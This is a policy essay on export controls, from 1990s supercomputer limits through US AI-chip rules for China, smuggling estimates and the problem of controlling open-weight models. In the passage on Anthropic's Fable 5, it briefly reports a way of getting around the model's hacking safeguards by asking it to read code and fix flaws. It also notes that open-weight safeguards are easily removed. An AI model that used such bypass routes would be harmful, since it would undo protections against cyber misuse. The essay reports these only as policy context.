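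Ordinary computers also keep getting faster, while the computing power needed for a given job does not increase and tends to fall as programmers find better methods, as has happened with AI training. Engineers had designed the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter aircraft, with a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. A G4 had nearly three times that rating, although a buyer would still have lacked the software and engineers needed to design such an aircraft.

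Goodman and colleagues expected U to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. New military uses might appear at higher speeds, but somebody would have to show that they mattered. In a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly hard to name a military application that clearly satisfied all three premises.

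The test is sound, but its results depend on the quality of the estimates. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the first Stanford study for giving no empirical evidence that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study suggested, for example, that a model might become hard to track once 200 to several thousand units had been sold. It also examined only American military uses, because the government had not collected enough information on what other countries could do. Officials then required licenses to sell military buyers computers above 2,000 MTOPS, well below the study's estimate of U, and could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that number.

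### How long a limit lasts

Suppose ordinary computers run at speed N and become g times faster every year. After t years they run at N × g^t. They reach a fixed limit L when

N × g^t = L

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = log(L/N) / log(g)

If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they will reach an export limit set at four times today's ordinary speed in three years. Doubling the limit delays this by only another 18 months.

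By the same formula and rate, computers become 26 percent faster in six months. Because the 1997 law imposed a six-month wait, a new limit less than 26 percent above the speed of ordinary machines would be out of date before it took effect. The Clinton administration promised in July 1999 to review its policy every six months, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2000), but the law delayed each change in the notification limit by six months.

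The answer also depends heavily on which computers count as ordinary. In August 2000 officials expected a mass-market chip rated at 6,100 MTOPS that fall and widely available eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 early the next year. They set the limit at 28,000. If speeds doubled every 18 months, computers with one of those chips would have taken more than three years to reach the limit, and the eight-processor machines about two months.

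Desktops improved more slowly than this. Most new ones in 2004 had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000, so the limit of August 2000 would still not have covered them. The pressure to raise the limit came from business servers, and officials based the increase to 190,000 on a server with 32 processors. Computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become about a hundred times faster in ten years, while the limit rose nearly a thousandfold. Faster computers therefore probably explain only part of the increase. Officials also became willing to allow sales of larger machines.

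Letting the limit rise automatically as computers improve would spare ordinary buyers, but it would eventually release the machines the control was meant to stop. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already described fixed thresholds for supercomputers as obsolete and suggested indexing them. One later proposal was to require a license only for computers fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful. Indexing would keep L/N roughly constant, but the power needed to simulate a warhead doesn't rise as desktops improve, so the limit would eventually pass A.

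### Clusters of cheap machines

Requiring an export license for each fast computer does little if a buyer can connect many slow ones. In a cluster, a program divides a large problem among separate computers, which exchange results over a network. In 2000 GAO called the export controls ineffective for this reason. People had already built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, while a single computer rated above 28,000 MTOPS needed an export license.

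Even an inefficient cluster could exceed the limit. If each computer had a rating of 3,500 MTOPS and two-thirds of the computing power went to waste, 24 of them would match a 28,000-MTOPS machine. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated that connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Much of the software was free, and a research center in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster. In 2003 researchers at the University of Illinois built one from about 70 PlayStation 2 consoles, which made the Japanese ministry's concern seem slightly more reasonable but did not make its permits seem more useful.

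Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a supplier's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand, although this mattered less in countries where skilled labor was cheap and plentiful. Some problems are also hard to split among processors because each step depends on the result of the one before. Processors then sit idle much of the time, and adding more of them hardly speeds up the work.

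American officials disagreed about how much clustering weakened the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the State Department maintained that clustering had made effective control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer. Both could be right about different tasks, since the controls were already close to futile for problems that divide easily but could still slow a country down on problems that need constant communication between processors.

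Governments could have controlled the network equipment instead, but manufacturers in many countries already sold it cheaply. Only some of the fastest connections were still specialized enough to control. The United States returned to this idea in 2022, when its new rules on AI chips took into account how fast a chip could exchange data with others.

### Time and information about buyers

Defenders of the controls can point to the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which the Soviet bloc had secretly obtained and used Western supercomputers, and thought the policy had been effective "beyond reasonable expectations". After the bloc collapsed, Western observers confirmed that its technology was in a poor state, though central planning was presumably to blame as well as the export controls.

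The controls still had some effect in the late 1990s. GAO found in 1998 that American companies dominated foreign sales. Their few competitors were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar controls. Russia had reportedly never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS and was 3 to 10 years behind the West, while China's confirmed machines reached about 2,500. A tier 3 country that wanted something much faster therefore could not simply buy it from another supplier.

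Whether delaying access to fast computers made anyone safer depended on the weapon. The first designers of atomic bombs used slide rules, and the Energy Department judged personal computers adequate for the simple weapons a new nuclear state could make. Fast computers would be most useful to a country that already had data from nuclear tests and wanted to improve its warheads without more testing, and the department thought China would gain the most. Complete three-dimensional simulations of a nuclear explosion were thought to need about a million MTOPS, five times the 2002 limit on computers that exporters could sell freely.

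GAO also doubted that the government always had to raise the limit when it did. Raising a limit too early gives up the delay that the control could still provide. The president justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would make 32-processor servers with the new Itanium chip widely available by early 2002. When GAO asked the companies that May, only Unisys was making one. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted to sell the machines, and the Commerce Department had not formally checked it.

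The rules also helped the government learn who was buying, because sellers had to record buyers' names and addresses and the intended use. The controls did not prevent two sales that violated them, but they gave the government grounds to act on both. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a license, and the United States got it back that November. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov evaded the controls to obtain a group of IBM computers after American officials had refused to approve such exports. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the computers to a civilian center in the same town.

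This information became less complete as the limits rose. Approved licenses for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters took over much of the screening of buyers, and some listed resellers as the final users. By January 2002 officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, including some for computers that were no longer fast enough to control. An inspector who got in could confirm that the machine was in the right building, but officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that its owner could easily hide what it was calculating.

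## US controls on AI chips for China since 2022

The export limits of the 1990s weakened because buyers could link cheap computers made by companies in many countries. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialized chips that very few companies can make. The United States began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules every year since.

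### Why chips look easier to control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Their reasons were that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a few companies dominate its supply.

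A large AI cluster is detectable because it fills a big building and uses a lot of electricity. Twenty thousand H100s need more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centers in the world were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Satellite images would reveal most of these buildings, but not what the computers inside were calculating. A government could hide a cluster underground or inside a factory, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no underground AI supercomputer.

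Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. But the holder can also rent the chip to someone on another continent, and this became a serious gap in the American rules.

Computing power is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Chips usually run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the rating is about the same at either length.

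The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print the pattern of a circuit on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. ASML sells them to a handful of chipmakers, the most important of which is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips and had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. Nvidia, which designs AI chips but owns no factories, had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make. Other firms build the chips into servers for data centers, many of which belong to a few large cloud companies.

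A restriction on one step of chipmaking affects every later step. The American government can restrict factories in Taiwan because its rules cover chips made abroad with American technology or software, which nearly all foreign chipmakers use. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship any extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China, so Chinese factories rely on older machines that print fine patterns in several passes. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can make fairly advanced chips this way, but at higher cost and with more defects.

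Sastry and colleagues also listed ways hardware controls could fail. Restrictions give buyers a reason to smuggle chips and other countries a reason to build their own supply chains. The researchers advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to review the list of controlled chips periodically.

### Four years of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. BIS has expanded them "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

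| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for sending China fast AI chips and equipment for advanced chip factories | Tighter |
| October 2023 | A stricter test of which chips are too fast | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more factory equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
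| April 2025 | Licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the faster H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licenses for data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The 2022 rule applied to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Selling these chips to China was legal until late 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3 × 10^24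 FLOP, a third of the European Union's threshold.

The October 2023 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), closed this gap. It dropped the data-exchange test and added a test of speed relative to chip size. The rule also covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, so Nvidia made a slightly slower card for China. Nvidia also designed the H20 for data centers there. The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its very fast memory made it useful for inference.

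The gaming card was an early case of threshold erosion, and more were likely to follow. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2023 that AI chips' performance per dollar was doubling roughly every two years. CNAS was writing about smuggling, which is easier when there are more controlled chips.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the broadest of these rules. It would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies and caps for most other countries. It also covered the unreleased weights of certain advanced models. Companies and allied governments protested, and BIS gave up enforcing the rule within four months. That left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS (2026) had to explain in May that chips for Chinese companies' operations abroad still needed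 licenses. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023.

By then the government had loosened the rules for sales inside China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP.

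The terms appeared a month later in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licenses for such chips. It now judges each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. The H200 qualifies for this review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must have know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited organizations from renting the chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

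The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. A presidential proclamation puts a 25 percent tariff on such imports when the final customer is abroad, according to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm.

Under the rule, a Chinese company could apply for H200s for a data center in Shanghai with some hope of success, but BIS would still presume denial if the company wanted to own the same chips in Singapore. The rules did generally allow Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centers that others owned abroad.

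The rule of November 19, 2026 also restricts remote computing. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using it to get around the limits on physical shipments. Sellers need a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. This is about 760 H100s, which at full speed would take five months to reach the European Union's threshold. Linked data centers count as one. According to Morrison Foerster, operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a license. The rule also formally abolishes most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

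The export controls do not limit how large a model anyone may train. American companies can buy as many chips as they can afford, and the controls do not require them to use those chips safely. Because the controls are meant to slow a rival country, they are evidence about whether a government can keep chips from a determined buyer. They provide little evidence about whether it could stop every developer, including domestic ones, from building dangerous AI.

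### How many chips reached China anyway

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. Its researchers first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on the way to lawful customers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted allegations that might be false and shipments that might never have arrived, then adjusted for undetected smuggling by assuming that about a quarter had been detected, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of 530,000. They then estimated the number of active sellers in China's gray market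 and how many chips each one sold, which gave 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about what nobody has seen. Nearly nine-tenths of the chips in the first count come from only two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. They state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it counted the equipment in Megaspeed's data centers. Neither case has produced a verdict.

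Other estimates are of a similar size. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000, but it used part of the CNAS method, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

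A newer estimate is higher. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That much power would run roughly 1.2 million H100s in servers. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would raise the number of H100-equivalents, but the power figure may include cooling, which would lower it.

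Smuggling on this scale far exceeds what the Soviet bloc seems to have managed with supercomputers. It also grew quickly, with Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 three times that for 2024. Enforcement was weak. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

Prices help explain the growth. Before the American ban of April 2025, Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or around $80,000 per H100-equivalent. The chips in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, and buyers on the gray market pay up to twice that. A smuggled chip could therefore provide computing power for less than half the price of a legal one. This comparison understates the H20's value for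 inference, where its fast memory makes it better than its speed suggests, but for training the smuggled chips were much cheaper.

Even so, smuggling supplied only part of what China wanted. Epoch AI estimated that the smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, made up about a third of the computing power in China and 3 percent of the world's. That would put China's total share at about 9 percent, excluding chips that its companies rented abroad. The American developer xAI had about as much computing power as the smuggled chips provided.

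It is hard to know how many AI chips China would have had without the controls. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had recently provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. If China had kept buying a fifth of the world's AI chips, it would have had about twice its actual share. The controls' true effect may be smaller, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips in expectation of tighter rules, and American spending has since grown for reasons unrelated to China.

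The American government may not know the figures much better than outsiders do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the government has a credible secret count, and argues that it needs know-your-customer rules to find out how companies get around existing controls. Nvidia has begun to do some of this itself, and will make smaller cloud providers verify who is using its chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

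### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20 percent.

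The shortage was uneven, though. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Chips may have been easy to find for small customers but not for developers who needed thousands of the best ones in one place.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026. People who think the controls are futile often point to this small gap.

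But a large shortage of computing power would produce only a short lag in a field that moves this fast. Suppose that a Chinese developer always has 1/k as much computing power for training as the American leader, and that both use equally good methods. Suppose also that the leader's effective computing power, counting both larger training runs and better methods, grows G-fold every year. The Chinese developer then reaches each level L years after the leader, where

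G^L = k, so L = log(k) / log(G)

Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient every year, G is the product of the two, 12. A fourfold shortage of compute would then put the Chinese developer about seven months behind, and a tenfold shortage about eleven months. Even a hundredfold shortage would put it less than two years behind.

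So the controls could have severely cut Chinese developers' computing power even though the gap is small. The gap doesn't prove that they did, because Chinese models were already behind before October 2022, and skill, money and data also affect it. Chinese developers can narrow the gap by reading published research and by training on American models' answers.

The exemptions and reversals make the effect even harder to measure. Chinese developers could buy H800s for much of 2023 and H20s for over a year after that, and they could rent faster chips abroad until November 2026. Nobody has yet seen how far behind Chinese developers would fall under a control that lasted several years without such gaps. The claim that controls are futile is therefore unproven for chip controls in general, but fairly strong for controls that leave out rented chips and have little money for enforcement.

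### Whether the controls help Huawei

Nvidia's main argument is that the controls backfire. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which runs only on its chips, so switching suppliers takes a lot of work. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to switch anyway. Its engineers then help fix faults in Huawei's software, which makes Huawei's chips more attractive to the next customer. Eventually Huawei might sell a complete system to other countries, and the United States would lose the income and the ability to cut off anyone's supply.

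Nvidia has lost sales. Huang said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and the company expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion from the H20 ban alone. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the controls may have helped Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, in a way that subsidies never could. Castellano writes for an investors' website and is concerned with sales, but Chinese companies could take $70 billion of business from Nvidia and still leave China with less computing power than it would have bought without the controls.

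The Commerce Department accepted part of Nvidia's argument in January 2026, when it eased the rules on the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling the chip under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to become self-sufficient long before 2022. Its government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014. A year later, its *Made in China 2025* plan called for domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components by 2025. Huawei released its first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist the same year, which encouraged an effort that was already under way.

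This reply fits the Chinese government better than Chinese companies. Officials wanted domestic chips, but the companies that trained models mostly kept buying Nvidia's. CNAS examined 22 notable Chinese models in 2025 and found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips. The controls probably did more than any subsidy to make those companies consider switching to Chinese chips.

Huawei has struggled to make enough chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some analysts expected far more, partly because Huawei had obtained a large stock of components from TSMC, which American officials were investigating. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chips in 2026. Each is rated at about four-fifths of the speed of an H100, so together they would equal about 2 percent of the computing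 power the world had at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that US limits on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to mass-produce chips, and that Chinese chips depend on unreliable and badly documented software. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least a few more years. A December 2024 rule in the Federal Register also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei's chips need.

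The controls on chips thus increased demand for Huawei's products, while the controls on equipment and memory limited the supply. Nvidia's argument is much stronger if a government restricts only finished chips, because a Chinese manufacturer with modern lithography machines could quickly make replacements.

China's recent behavior supports both sides. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that in December 2025, within days of Trump's announcement about the H200, White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" that chip too. Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026. By November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US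 Approval* (2026). A government that turns down good foreign chips to protect its own industry would probably have favored that industry whatever the United States did. But Nvidia can reply that the controls led China to avoid depending on an American supplier, and that easing them could not restore its trust.

The disagreement is partly about timing. The controls reduce China's computing power now but may increase it later, if they speed up the development of a Chinese supply chain. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will matter most has good reason to accept that tradeoff. Nvidia's case against the controls is stronger if the competition lasts for decades.

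### Costs outside the chip trade

China has also retaliated. In May 2023 it barred the American memory maker Micron from important infrastructure projects, and that summer it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024, a day after the US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China.

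A larger dispute followed in the autumn of 2025. On September 30, BIS published a rule extending its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Less than two weeks later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply, so it had a chokepoint of its own. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. The American suspension took effect on November 10 (Federal Register, 2025). China got a related rule suspended within weeks, but it could not make the United States abandon the chip controls.

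Other countries have had less bargaining power. The November 2026 rule adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because BIS fears that companies will divert chips to China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out. American companies operating in the five countries can avoid the license requirement if the seller files reports, but a Brazilian university buying the same chips generally needs a license, even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

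## Downloadable AI models: control after release

The American chip controls made it harder for Chinese companies to train AI models, but did not stop them from publishing the models they trained. In August 2026, four of the five best open-weight models came from China, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Nobody can take these models back once people have downloaded them.

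### Why a release is permanent

The weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers, so every request goes through them. The company can keep records, refuse a request, suspend an account, repair a fault for everyone at once or turn the model off. People who download an open-weight model can run it without an internet connection. The developer sees none of their requests, and its later repairs don't reach the copies they already have. Users can also often remove the model's safeguards easily, as Hedlin points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

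A developer who regrets releasing a model can delete the download page, but copies will remain on other websites and private disks. People also publish altered versions. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 100,000 models derived from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. A government that wanted to recall Qwen would face the same problem as with PGP, and would also have to find the altered versions.

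### What it takes to run one

A computer needs to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. If a model has P billion weights and each takes up b bits, they need

P × b / 8 gigabytes

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes 18 of them. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the price of an H100 at $40,000 in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), so 18 would cost $720,000. They would draw about 23 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric car chargers. Most individuals can't afford this, but many companies and universities can, and others can rent the chips. Renting all 18 would cost $54 an hour, assuming $3 an hour for each chip.

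A user gets a very capable system for that money. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and other tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

Smaller models need much less memory. One with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It is less capable than Kimi K3, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with the best performance of any model within a year or less.

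### How long an ability stays exclusive

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long the best open-weight models take to match a score that a closed model has already reached. It found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. The average difference in scores was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

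The lag depends on the ability being tested. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, while the British government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven in July. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, it was about seven months. The lag has appeared considerably larger on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones, perhaps because developers train their models to do well on the public questions.

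Hedlin writes that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing, but Epoch AI's overall figure was slightly larger in 2026 than in October 2025, when it was around three months. The increase may not mean much because the figures cover different periods, but they don't show that open models are about to catch up. They suggest that a new ability remains exclusive to closed models for roughly four to seven months, and that people with a good gaming computer get something similar within about a year. Companies also have unreleased models, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer.

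### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because it was unusually good at hacking. The company gave it to selected organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. If open-weight models take about six months to catch up, the decision gives them about that long to make repairs before anyone can download a comparable model.

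On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. An American official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, whose article *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

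Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reason for the order. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent procedure set out in law.

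The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to Alexander and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

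The order took effect within hours, so a government can control a hosted model. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to detect attacks and study how people got past the safeguards. If Fable had been open-weight, the government could have made Anthropic stop distributing it, but every copy people had downloaded in the first three days would have kept working.

The order also had serious drawbacks. It was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too, on the basis of a letter that gave no details of the danger. People who want models that no government can switch off can now cite the order as a good example.

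### Where a government could intervene

| Point of control | What a government could do | Whom it would have to watch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | License large training runs, or forbid those meant for open release | Data centers and large developers | Small models and those already released |
| Before release | Require tests, registration or a license to publish weights | Developers with finished models | Stolen weights and foreign developers |
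| Hosting services | Make websites remove files, or stop cloud companies from running them | Companies, and possibly their customers | Private copies and foreign services |
| The user's machine | Search for forbidden weights or block them | Everyone with a suitable computer | Computers that are offline or altered |

Controls before training or release would not require monitoring ordinary users. Alexander estimates that the most recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million each to train, so only a few organizations can make one, though more will be able to as training gets cheaper. These controls would still limit what developers may publish, which in the United States would probably lead to a dispute like those over encryption code.

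Controls on hosting services are harder to judge. A cloud company can refuse to run Kimi K3, which would affect most people who can't afford 18 H100s. Refusing to run a model that fits on a gaming card would have little effect. Just Security, a website on national security law, objects to export controls on open models because developers would have to identify everyone who downloads one, which would end open access, and because the controls would do little about domestic misuse. A rule requiring cloud companies to check how customers use a model would also cover private conversations.

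Only control at the user's machine would need the mass surveillance that critics of AI regulation fear. Sastry and colleagues wrote that a copy of a model can run on relatively little computing power, which makes it extremely difficult to find the computers running it. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a critical essay on their work, quotes this passage and argues that restricting software or published models would take extreme surveillance and control of engineers and researchers, though it is more favorable to a neutral limit on hardware. Its argument about surveillance is strong for weights that are already public, but requiring a few dozen companies to get approval before publishing would be much less intrusive. After weights are published, a government can still prosecute people who use a model to commit crimes, as it does with other software.

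### China's releases and the American response

The United States has no direct control over the release of Chinese models. As BOFIT explains, Chinese developers publish weights partly to attract users, to whom they hope to sell cloud services and support. The Chinese government could tell them to stop, which would leave most of the best open-weight models without successors.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in July for openness and open source, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against treating the remark about open source as settled policy. On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when models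 containing restricted technology are deployed abroad. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology that was already public would be exempt, so the proposal would not recall it.

Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that, six days later, an account linked to Chinese state television said the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that China was making clear it could cut off the supply but was not doing so. Public comments on the proposal closed on November 15, and the government did not seem to have published final rules by early December.

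The June order to Anthropic had treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese proposal leaves hosted access alone and covers transfers of the technology. China's approach better reflects the fact that a company can later cut off access to a hosted model but can't take back technology it has transferred.

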